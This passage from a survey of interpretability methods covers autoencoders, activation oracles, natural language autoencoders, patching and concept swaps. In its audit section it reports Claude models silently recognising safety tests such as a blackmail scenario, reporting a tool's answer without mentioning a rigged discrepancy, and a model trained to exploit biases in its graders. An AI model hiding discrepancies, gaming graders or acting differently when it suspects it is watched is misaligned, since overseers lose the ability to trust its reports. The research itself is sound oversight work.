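Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features either reappeared nearly every time or hardly ever. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

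As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't random noise, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. Similarly, two people can both describe every location on a flat map correctly while one uses north and east and the other uses northeast and southeast. Gerasimov and colleagues then collected the stable features from many runs and used them to start new autoencoders, which explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

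One practical check is therefore to train several autoencoders and rely mainly on features that reappear. The unstable features were also active less often on average, 0.18% of the time compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, so discarding them has little effect over a large body of text. But it could still remove the one feature that mattered for a particular sum.

### Features in networks that learned nothing

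In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models can't have learned any concepts, yet in many settings, especially with larger models, the features' labels scored about as well as those from trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

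A network with random weights still starts from the same vector every time it processes the word "small", so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose weights were random except in its embedding and unembedding tables, one feature's label began "Adjectives describing size". In its three strongest examples, the feature was active only on the word "small".

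Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the label scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, most features were active on only one or a few tokens at every depth. The researchers claim only that a high average label score can't show that an autoencoder has learned something from a trained model, not that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

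Korznikov and colleagues ran a complementary test on trained models, restricting what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. This version scored 0.87 on labels (compared with 0.90 for normal training), 0.69 on picking out concepts such as sentiment (compared with 0.72), and 0.73 on using features to edit facts in the model's answers (compared with 0.72).

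These similar scores don't mean that random directions are as good as learned ones. A 37-degree range leaves a lot of room for learning when there are more than 70,000 directions. When the directions were completely fixed at random, the variance explained in one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores in another fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. Fixed directions could still match normal training at picking out a concept with a single feature; both scored 0.70. With so many features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

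### What each method adds to a path

A probe is usually the better choice when a researcher is looking for a specific quantity and can label examples of it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites an evaluation in which sparse autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks. For the sum, the researcher knows to look for 21 and can easily generate thousands of labelled examples.

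An autoencoder can suggest quantities that nobody thought to label. For instance, if the model works out the last digit of the answer separately, the autoencoder might learn a feature for numbers ending in 9. But if no such feature appears, the autoencoder may have missed it.

The two methods can also be combined. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder to break down a probe for whether a statement is true. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect whether Gemma 2 9B answered "True" or "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. That is about nine times the number expected by chance, but most of the features most aligned with the probe were still not among those that most affected the answer.

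They then deleted features while the model ran. Deleting 54 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. When they repeated the experiment on different samples with fewer features, the gap was smaller, at about 10% against 6%. They had chosen the first group partly for its effect on the answer, so some gap was expected. But the experiment shows that even when a probe's direction matters, most of the features that make it up may contribute little to the model's behaviour.

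Both methods can supply candidate intermediates for a reasoning path, each with a layer and a token position. For example, a probe might find 21 at the closing bracket after layer 20, and an autoencoder might have a feature for 42 that is active at the "=" sign after layer 30. The model could have doubled the 21 to get 42, or it could have added 8 and 34 without using the 21. The probe and autoencoder results would be the same in either case.

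## Having a language model describe a snapshot in sentences

Researchers can train a language model, called an activation verbalizer, to describe a snapshot in sentences, instead of training a probe or labelling an autoencoder's features. In principle, a verbalizer could write that a network has added 4 and 17 to get 21 and is about to double it, which a ranked list of words can't express. But language models can write equally fluent accounts of steps that never took place.

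### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about a snapshot. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four models, starting each one from a copy of the model it would read. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each snapshot, and the question:

Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

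After the oracle's second layer, the program adds one snapshot to the residual stream at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the stream at the placeholder, v is the snapshot, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. If h has length 10, snapshots of length 50 and 200 are both rescaled to length 10, so the oracle receives a snapshot's direction but not its length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some questions are about an instruction given to the model, such as what tone it has to take. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. For the rest, the oracles have to give the tokens just before or after the ones the snapshots came from. The researchers knew the right answers because they had the original text in every case.

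They then tested the oracles on secrets that did not appear in any prompt. Other researchers had retrained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. The oracle's training snapshots came only from the original Gemma, so it could not have learned the words in advance. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, a version of the logit lens. Its score is far above chance, so it must have extracted some information about the word from the snapshots.

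Nobody knows the correct answers to questions about a network's reasoning steps, so an oracle has to answer them using what it learned from simpler questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists several faults in current oracles, including vague answers and hallucinations. It also describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the snapshot and answers from that. For example, an oracle that recovers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" can calculate the result itself, whether or not the model being studied did. The paper proposes improving the training conversations and using snapshots from several layers and positions.

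The oracle can also base a false answer on something in the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### Natural language autoencoders

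A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, and another researcher, Chalnev, arrived at a closely related one independently. It works like a sparse autoencoder that uses a written description in place of a list of feature strengths:

snapshot h → verbalizer → description z → reconstructor → rebuilt snapshot ĥ

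The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description, and the snapshot replaces the embedding of one token in that prompt. The reconstructor is a copy of the same model cut off at the layer the snapshot came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its activations at the last token into ĥ. The reconstructor never receives the snapshot, so anything it gets right about a particular snapshot has to come from the description.

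Training minimizes the average reconstruction error:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average snapshot. If the snapshots' average squared distance is 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. Early runs that started from plain copies of the model were unstable, and some ended in garbled text even though the FVE went up. The researchers therefore added a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Claude saw the passage but not the activations, so its lists were educated guesses. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to write the list from the snapshot,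 and the reconstructor to produce the snapshot from the list. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its outputs, produced the remaining improvement. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same snapshot, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the snapshot from each. If one description gives an error of 0.2 and another gives 0.1, training makes descriptions like the second more likely, whatever they contain. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm-start style, and the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

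This takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Fraser-Taliante and colleagues found little sign that the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code hidden in ordinary-looking text. The FVE fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

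### The carrot and the rabbit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier research had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme at the end of the first line. The verbalizer's description of Opus 4.6's snapshot at that line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, before the word had appeared. It also quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

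To find out whether the rabbit mattered, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. During the model's forward pass, they then added the difference to the residual stream at the line break, in one layer. Adding a chosen vector to a model's activations in this way is called steering.

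When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the snapshot with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6's rhyme didn't change. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used an autoencoder for the layer where the earlier research had located the plan.

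The experiment shows that the edited part of the description corresponds to a direction that affects the rhyme. But adding a "mouse" direction might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number, and it almost always gave an even one. They took descriptions of a snapshot from the instruction about rewards, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit didn't introduce the numbers the model went on to write, so it can't have worked just by promoting them. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's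 public service.

### Audits of Claude models

Anthropic used these descriptions when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model began writing in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. One of the prompts contained the word "vodka", but references to Russian appeared before that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

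This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from weak clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This strongly supports the descriptions because the evidence is independent of the verbalizer.

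In another case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another, supported this account by showing features for numbers ending in 91 on the original problem, before the tool ran.

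The most prominent use was to look for signs that the model recognized a test without saying so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

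To measure this more widely, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They counted more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They counted only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

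Donnelly and colleagues could use their "§" sign to check their results against what the model really represents. Nobody can do that here, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model toward recognizing tests and fell when they steered it away. When they made the prompts for some evaluations more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were within the noise. So the measure is probably useful for comparing evaluations with one another, but a figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model recognized one test in five. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, because 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage.

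### Claims that the text doesn't support

Many of the statements in these descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model had been reading, because those can be checked against the text itself. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64% of claims about general themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details.

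*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text before the snapshot. In a separate test, a language model had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates using only the description.

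| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can be mostly false and still carry a great deal of information. For a text about a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different invented names, but it was right that the text had just given the performer's real name.

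The first column may overstate the problem because it compares the descriptions with the text rather than with the network. If a network has planned to end a line with "rabbit", a description that correctly reports this plan could count as unsupported. But a plan can't explain why the descriptions give the same man three different names.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders on three open models, false claims became more common as the FVE rose. Training doesn't remove false claims partly because the reward depends only on how well the text helps the reconstructor. True information can also go unrewarded. Suppose a snapshot is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this to "north or south" is informative, but those two directions average to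 zero, just as all four did, so the reconstructor's best single guess has the same expected error as before.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the snapshot along with the description. If the noisy copy points somewhere between north and east, the description "north or south" lets the reconstructor choose north, so this method rewards that description. Flow-NLA limited the growth in false claims while keeping most of the gain in useful information, but it still doesn't directly reward truth.

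Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, do reward truth, but for a narrower task, listing the instructions that a model has received. Leaving aside a penalty for lists of the wrong length, their score is

reward = share of instructions found − 0.4 × share of listed items invented

If a prompt has four instructions and the verbalizer lists three of them plus an invented one, it scores 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65. PRISM averaged 0.754, compared with 0.532 for the best earlier method. But the training needs the correct list of instructions for every example, and no such list exists for the steps of a calculation.

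### Rebuilding a snapshot from false statements

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies the right snapshot. A description can do that and still be wrong about what the snapshot does in the network. Chalnev's results fit this argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions could be used to pick the right snapshot out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but that he took this mostly as a sign that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

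An experiment from August 2026 tested how much reconstruction depends on the descriptions being true. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their warm start. One used Claude's usual guesses about each passage, and for the other, they told Claude to make every statement false. After the warm start, the FVE was 0.61 with the usual guesses and 0.33 with the false ones. By the end of reinforcement learning, these had risen to 0.70 and 0.68.

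The autoencoder that began with false statements almost caught up with the ordinary one in FVE, but a language model that compared its claims with the text still judged 99.3% of them implausible. The ordinary autoencoder's share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. An FVE of about 0.7 is therefore very little evidence that the sentences are true.

The false descriptions still contained some accurate information. Claude usually quoted the passage's last words correctly even when told to make everything up, and its inventions tended to stay near the topic. The last words may account for most of the FVE, since an autoencoder reached 0.67 when its warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which was about the last token.

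Reinforcement learning can remove some kinds of false content. In another run, the researchers added a sentence to every warm-start description saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because an identical sentence in every description takes up space without helping the reconstructor. False statements that vary with the snapshot can help the reconstructor, so the reward discourages them much less. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own training set-up, and a larger model might behave differently.

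### Whether a description adds to the prompt

Even a true description may contain only information that a researcher could get from the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether verbalizers pass on privileged information, meaning information available from a model's activations but not from its input. They tested two methods that predate natural language autoencoders, using models with 8 billion parameters. Patchscopes puts a snapshot into a language model with no extra training, and LIT trains the model to answer questions about snapshots, much like an activation oracle.

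Researchers often test verbalizers on facts such as the currency of the United States. LIT answered 64% of these questions correctly from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, and the same Llama model scored 64% when given only the text and the question. Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the original text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text were as accurate as LIT's on most of the tasks. A high score on such a test therefore can't show that a verbalizer reads anything from the activations beyond the input text.

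For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained Llama on their biographies. The verbalizers had never seen the biographies and got none of the answers right. The researchers then trained the verbalizer instead, on invented people the other model knew nothing about. LIT now gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Those facts couldn't have been in the activations, so the verbalizer was either drawing on its own knowledge or guessing. Guessing was easier because each question had at most ten possible answers.

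In one of Anthropic's audits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit biases in the systems that scored its answers, partly by training on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. An automated investigator with access to the autoencoder's descriptions could find the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, and some descriptions named the study. But the researchers had started the autoencoder from a copy of the misbehaving model, so the autoencoder's weights already contained that knowledge. Whether the information came from the snapshot or from the verbalizer may not matter for an audit, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to establish what the model represented at a particular step.

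The secret-word tests don't have this weakness, because Karvonen and colleagues' oracle learned only from the original Gemma. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's and gave the difference to a verbalizer, which recovered the secret word for most of the retrained models. Verbalizers can therefore convey information that is in neither the prompt nor their own training. Li and colleagues' results show that they often don't, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether a given description does.

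### Maths problems in a single forward pass

In July 2026, researchers tested whether descriptions reveal the steps of a calculation. They gave open models about 900 easy competition maths problems and told them to answer without writing any working. They had Anthropic's released autoencoders describe the snapshot at the last position before the answer.

Some descriptions looked promising. When asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 2. The description contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, along with some irrelevant numbers.

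Most were much less informative. Gemma got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right. Of the descriptions before those answers, 76% contained at least a hint of steps that could have led to the answer, but only 16% resembled a chain of thought. Only one description before its 78 wrong answers resembled one. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were similar, with 16% before right answers and none before wrong ones.

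The gap between right and wrong answers might mean that the models reasoned more coherently when they succeeded. But the verbalizer could also be guessing the problem and the answer from the snapshot and then inventing steps to connect them, which is easier when the answer is correct. The researchers tried to rule this out and couldn't. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make up descriptions from the problem statements alone, and the best of ten let the reconstructor rebuild the snapshot as well as the verbalizer's description did. They also gave an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B snapshots taken as Qwen read a problem. The oracle could produce a convincing solution with the right answer, apparently just as often when Qwen itself had got the problem badly wrong.

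The autoencoders were also too imprecise to track individual numbers reliably. The researchers made several versions of one problem that differed only in a price. For all three autoencoders, the average of the snapshots from these versions was closer to each snapshot than the autoencoder's reconstruction of it was. An autoencoder can score 0.7 on varied text and still miss small differences like the one between (4 + 17) and (4 + 18), because most of the variance in that text probably comes from larger differences, such as topic.

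The poor results may be only partly due to the verbalizers. Open models of this size may do little step-by-step reasoning in a single forward pass, so there may be few steps to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' Claude autoencoders might do better, but outsiders can't test them.

Reporting a link between cause and effect seems to be harder than reporting either one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked two open models opinion questions with and without pressure, such as a sentence saying that most people had chosen option C. Sood then used a simple classifier to predict three things from the words in each description, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On a set of survey questions, the classifier scored at least 0.98 for the answer the model gave, at least 0.81 for the direction of the pressure where Sood could measure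 it, and only about 0.6 for whether the pressure had changed the answer.

Linear probes on the same snapshots did better, so the verbalizer was leaving out information it could have used. Sood also added a sentence to the descriptions stating whether the pressure had changed the answer. True sentences helped the reconstructor no more than false ones, which suggests that the reward doesn't encourage the verbalizer to report whether the pressure had an effect. The classifier used only word choice, so it may have missed subtler signs. It scored 0.83 to 0.92 on a second set of questions, but these covered only 32 distinct claims, and the classifier may have relied on their shared wording.

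### Which claims to trust

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to a specific claim if it recurs at several token positions. They found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. On average, removing a true claim from a description also worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

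All of these checks used claims about the text, because those are the only claims researchers can easily verify. The same rules may or may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it looks, because snapshots from neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so the verbalizer may make the same mistake about several of them.

The advice suited the Russian answers, where the theme of the user's native language ran through long stretches of the transcript. It is less helpful for the sum, because the 21 is a detail that might be present at only one or two positions. If a description of the snapshot at the "=" sign included "the bracket comes to 21", a researcher would have reason to probe for a 21 there and test whether changing it changed the answer.

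## Changing a snapshot to find out what the network uses

A lens, a probe or a verbalizer can find a 21 in a network's activations. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change the activations during a forward pass and see whether the answer changes. The standard method, activation patching, replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another.

### One patch, step by step

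Patching usually starts with two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers:

clean: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 = 49

corrupted: ( 4 + 18 ) * 2 + 7 = 51

The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves one activation, such as the residual stream at the closing bracket after layer 20. They then run the corrupted prompt twice, once normally and once with a hook that overwrites the activation at the same token and layer with the saved one. In the second run, the later layers compute from the saved activation.

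A common measure is the score for "49" minus the score for "51". Suppose this difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch has restored three of the five points that the corruption removed:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

recovery = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A patch can also score below 0 or above 1.

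A difference of 1 makes "49" about 2.7 times as probable as "51", so this patch changes the answer. A patch with a recovery of 0.3 would have a real effect too, but it would leave the difference at −0.5 and the answer at 51. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, prefer scores to counts of changed answers for this reason. They point out that if one component consistently removes half of a model's preference for an answer, three such components together would reverse it.

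Repeating the patch at every layer and position maps where the difference between the prompts travels. Before the first layer, patching can only have an effect at the position of the 17, because the prompts are identical everywhere else, and after the last layer it can only have an effect at the "=" sign. Recovery at those two places is 1 by design, so the informative part of the map lies between them. If the network adds the numbers at the closing bracket, patching that position should give high recovery in some of the middle layers. But high recovery there wouldn't show what form the information takes, because the vector might contain 21 or it might contain a 17 that a later layer adds to the 4.

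The formula can also mislead when the corruption barely affects the model. Garg and Beck found that models often recover from damaged prompts on their own. If the clean difference is 3 and the corrupted one is 2.8, a change of only 0.1 counts as a recovery of 0.5. Some behaviours also have no single token to score. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that changing an instruction may change the task itself, and that scores for individual tokens are often too narrow to show whether a model is following the instruction.

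Researchers have used patching on language models since at least 2020, when an early study examined gender bias. If copying an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" makes the model answer "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part of the network that produced the activation probably helps recall where landmarks are. In 2022, Meng and colleagues popularized a version called causal tracing. According to Makelov and colleagues, Meng's team used it to locate factual knowledge in a model, then changed individual facts with a small edit to the weights. Hase and colleagues later found that these edits could work even in weights where the fact was supposedly not stored, so a successful edit was poor evidence of where the model kept the fact.

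### Restoring, removing and steering

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests sufficiency. If the copy restores the right answer, the activation is enough to produce that answer, given everything else in the corrupted run. In the example, the corrupted run still supplies the 2 and the 7.

Ablation removes an activation from a normal run to test whether the network needs it to produce its answer. The researcher can replace the activation with zeros, with its average over many prompts (mean ablation) or with its value on another prompt (resample ablation). If the answer stays the same, the network didn't need that activation.

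These tests can give different results for the same step, so a researcher who runs only one kind can miss steps the network uses. When a network has parallel routes to an answer, removing a step on one route may change nothing, so the step can look unnecessary even though the network uses it. A necessary step can also look insufficient. Suppose the network works out the last digit of the answer and its rough size separately. Removing either one ruins the answer, but if both are wrong in the corrupted run, restoring only one won't bring back 49.

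Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations, shows that a direction can influence the output. It is weaker evidence about the path the network takes without steering. This was the problem with steering the carrot couplet toward "mouse".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, describes a large ablation. At every token position in a band of layers, the researchers removed the ten most active directions found by the Jacobian lens, which associates a direction with each word. They spared the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so as not to simply suppress the answer. In the heaviest version, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step factual questions fell to near zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. If the ablation had simply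 broken the model, performance on these other tasks should have dropped too.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Patching an entire residual stream replaces everything in it at once. To test a single concept, Gurnee and colleagues instead exchanged the amounts of two lens directions and left the rest of the vector alone. If the direction for "spider" were the first entry of a vector and the direction for "ant" the second, the swap would do this:

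(4, 1, 7) becomes (1, 4, 7)

Real lens directions overlap and don't line up with single entries, so the method first works out how much of each direction the vector contains:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the two directions, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps them.

In one experiment, Claude received the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the activations at every token position changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

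The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high, given that the model had to work out a new answer from the replacement. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have reached those answers by another route, or the lens direction may have only roughly matched the one the model uses.

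The "ant" direction might contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would have worked by inserting the answer rather than a step toward it. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. If the "ant" swap worked only by inserting a 6, both kinds should work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept instead took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network. This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has the answer.

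A rhyming couplet gives independent support. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so it did more than make "light" more likely.

The network can also use the same direction in several different calculations. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They failed mostly when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens.

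In a further experiment, the researchers estimated each intermediate's direction without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each direction into a part built from at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed 61% of answers over 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed 28%. When they held the concept's lens directions at their original values during the swap, the remainder changed only 6% of answers, so most of its effect seems to have come from later layers writing the new concept back into those directions. Holding one representation fixed while changing another is a useful control whenever a network may store the same information twice.

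### Concepts that are readable but idle

A successful swap on one task doesn't show that the model uses the concept in other tasks. In the experiment with Spanish passages, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which author the model named and how it answered when asked directly what language the passage was in, but not the language in which it continued the text. The researchers also inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage and asked whether the language changed partway through. The model answered yes with or without the swap. If it had been comparing the inserted sentence with the swapped direction, it should have answered no, so the model didn't rely on the concept for this task, even though the concept was readable.

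The researchers found a similar pattern for the length of a line of text. They replaced lens directions for numbers in the forties with directions for numbers in the sixties. This changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65 when they asked how long a line was, and from F to S when they asked for the first letter of that number. But when they only asked Claude to continue the passage, it still broke its lines in the same place. The lens shows no numbers during that task, so the swap had little to change.

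### Activations the network never produces by itself

The clearest problem with interventions is that they can put a network into a state it would never reach on a real prompt, so its response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. For example, zero can be an extreme value for a neuron, so setting the neuron to zero may do more than remove its information.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, worked out how extreme. They studied language models that judge whether statements are true or false, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact they assert. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. The neutral value is the midpoint, 5. They measure any replacement as a dose:

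dose = (replacement − midpoint) / (clean value − midpoint)

On the true statement, leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of 1, and changing it to 4 gives −1, a full reversal. Setting it to zero gives (0 − 5)/(6 − 5) = −5. Zero ablation therefore replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" five times as strong as normal, rather than just removing it. On the false statement, setting the neuron to zero makes the existing signal five times as strong.

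Mean ablation is better on average but can fail on individual pairs. If the average is 5 and another pair has values of 5.6 and 5.4, replacing 5.6 with the average also gives a dose of −5. The result of resample ablation depends on which prompt supplies the replacement.

This problem makes the result depend on the kind of ablation. The simplest precaution is to take the replacement value from a closely matched prompt, so that it is at least one the network produces in a similar situation. Even then, the combination of activations can be unnatural. In the sum example, the closing bracket may hold a 21 after the patch while an earlier position still holds the 18.

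A second precaution is to compare the change with an equally large one that should not work. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) gave three small models facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and asked about one of the people. Shu removed a component that represented how the two attributes were related, then put back a direction learned from prompts with other names. In all three models, this brought the outputs closer to their original values than adding the reversed direction or a random direction of the same length. The size of the added vector alone therefore does not explain the effect.

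Shu also found that the same vector at the same strength had opposite effects on one model's choice of answer in two types of prompt with different answer words, so a steering experiment on one type of prompt can't establish what a direction does in general.

Researchers can also apply the patch where it should have no effect. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied how audio-language models use tone of voice. Patches at the answer position in a late layer changed the output in the expected direction, but patches at the same position in the first layer had almost no effect. Replacing the activations at all positions in the late layer could push the output the wrong way, so a larger patch is not necessarily a stronger test.

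### How the corrupted prompt affects the result

Patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. In the sum, changing 17 to 18 can show where the network handles the bracket, but not where it keeps the final 7, which is the same in both prompts.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, show how large the effect can be. They trained a three-layer model on sums with three inputs, in which each result wraps back to 0 at 50:

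intermediate = first input × second input + 1

answer = intermediate × third input + 1

With inputs of 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 13 and the answer is 66, which wraps around to 16. Before answering, the model produces six vectors instead of written reasoning.

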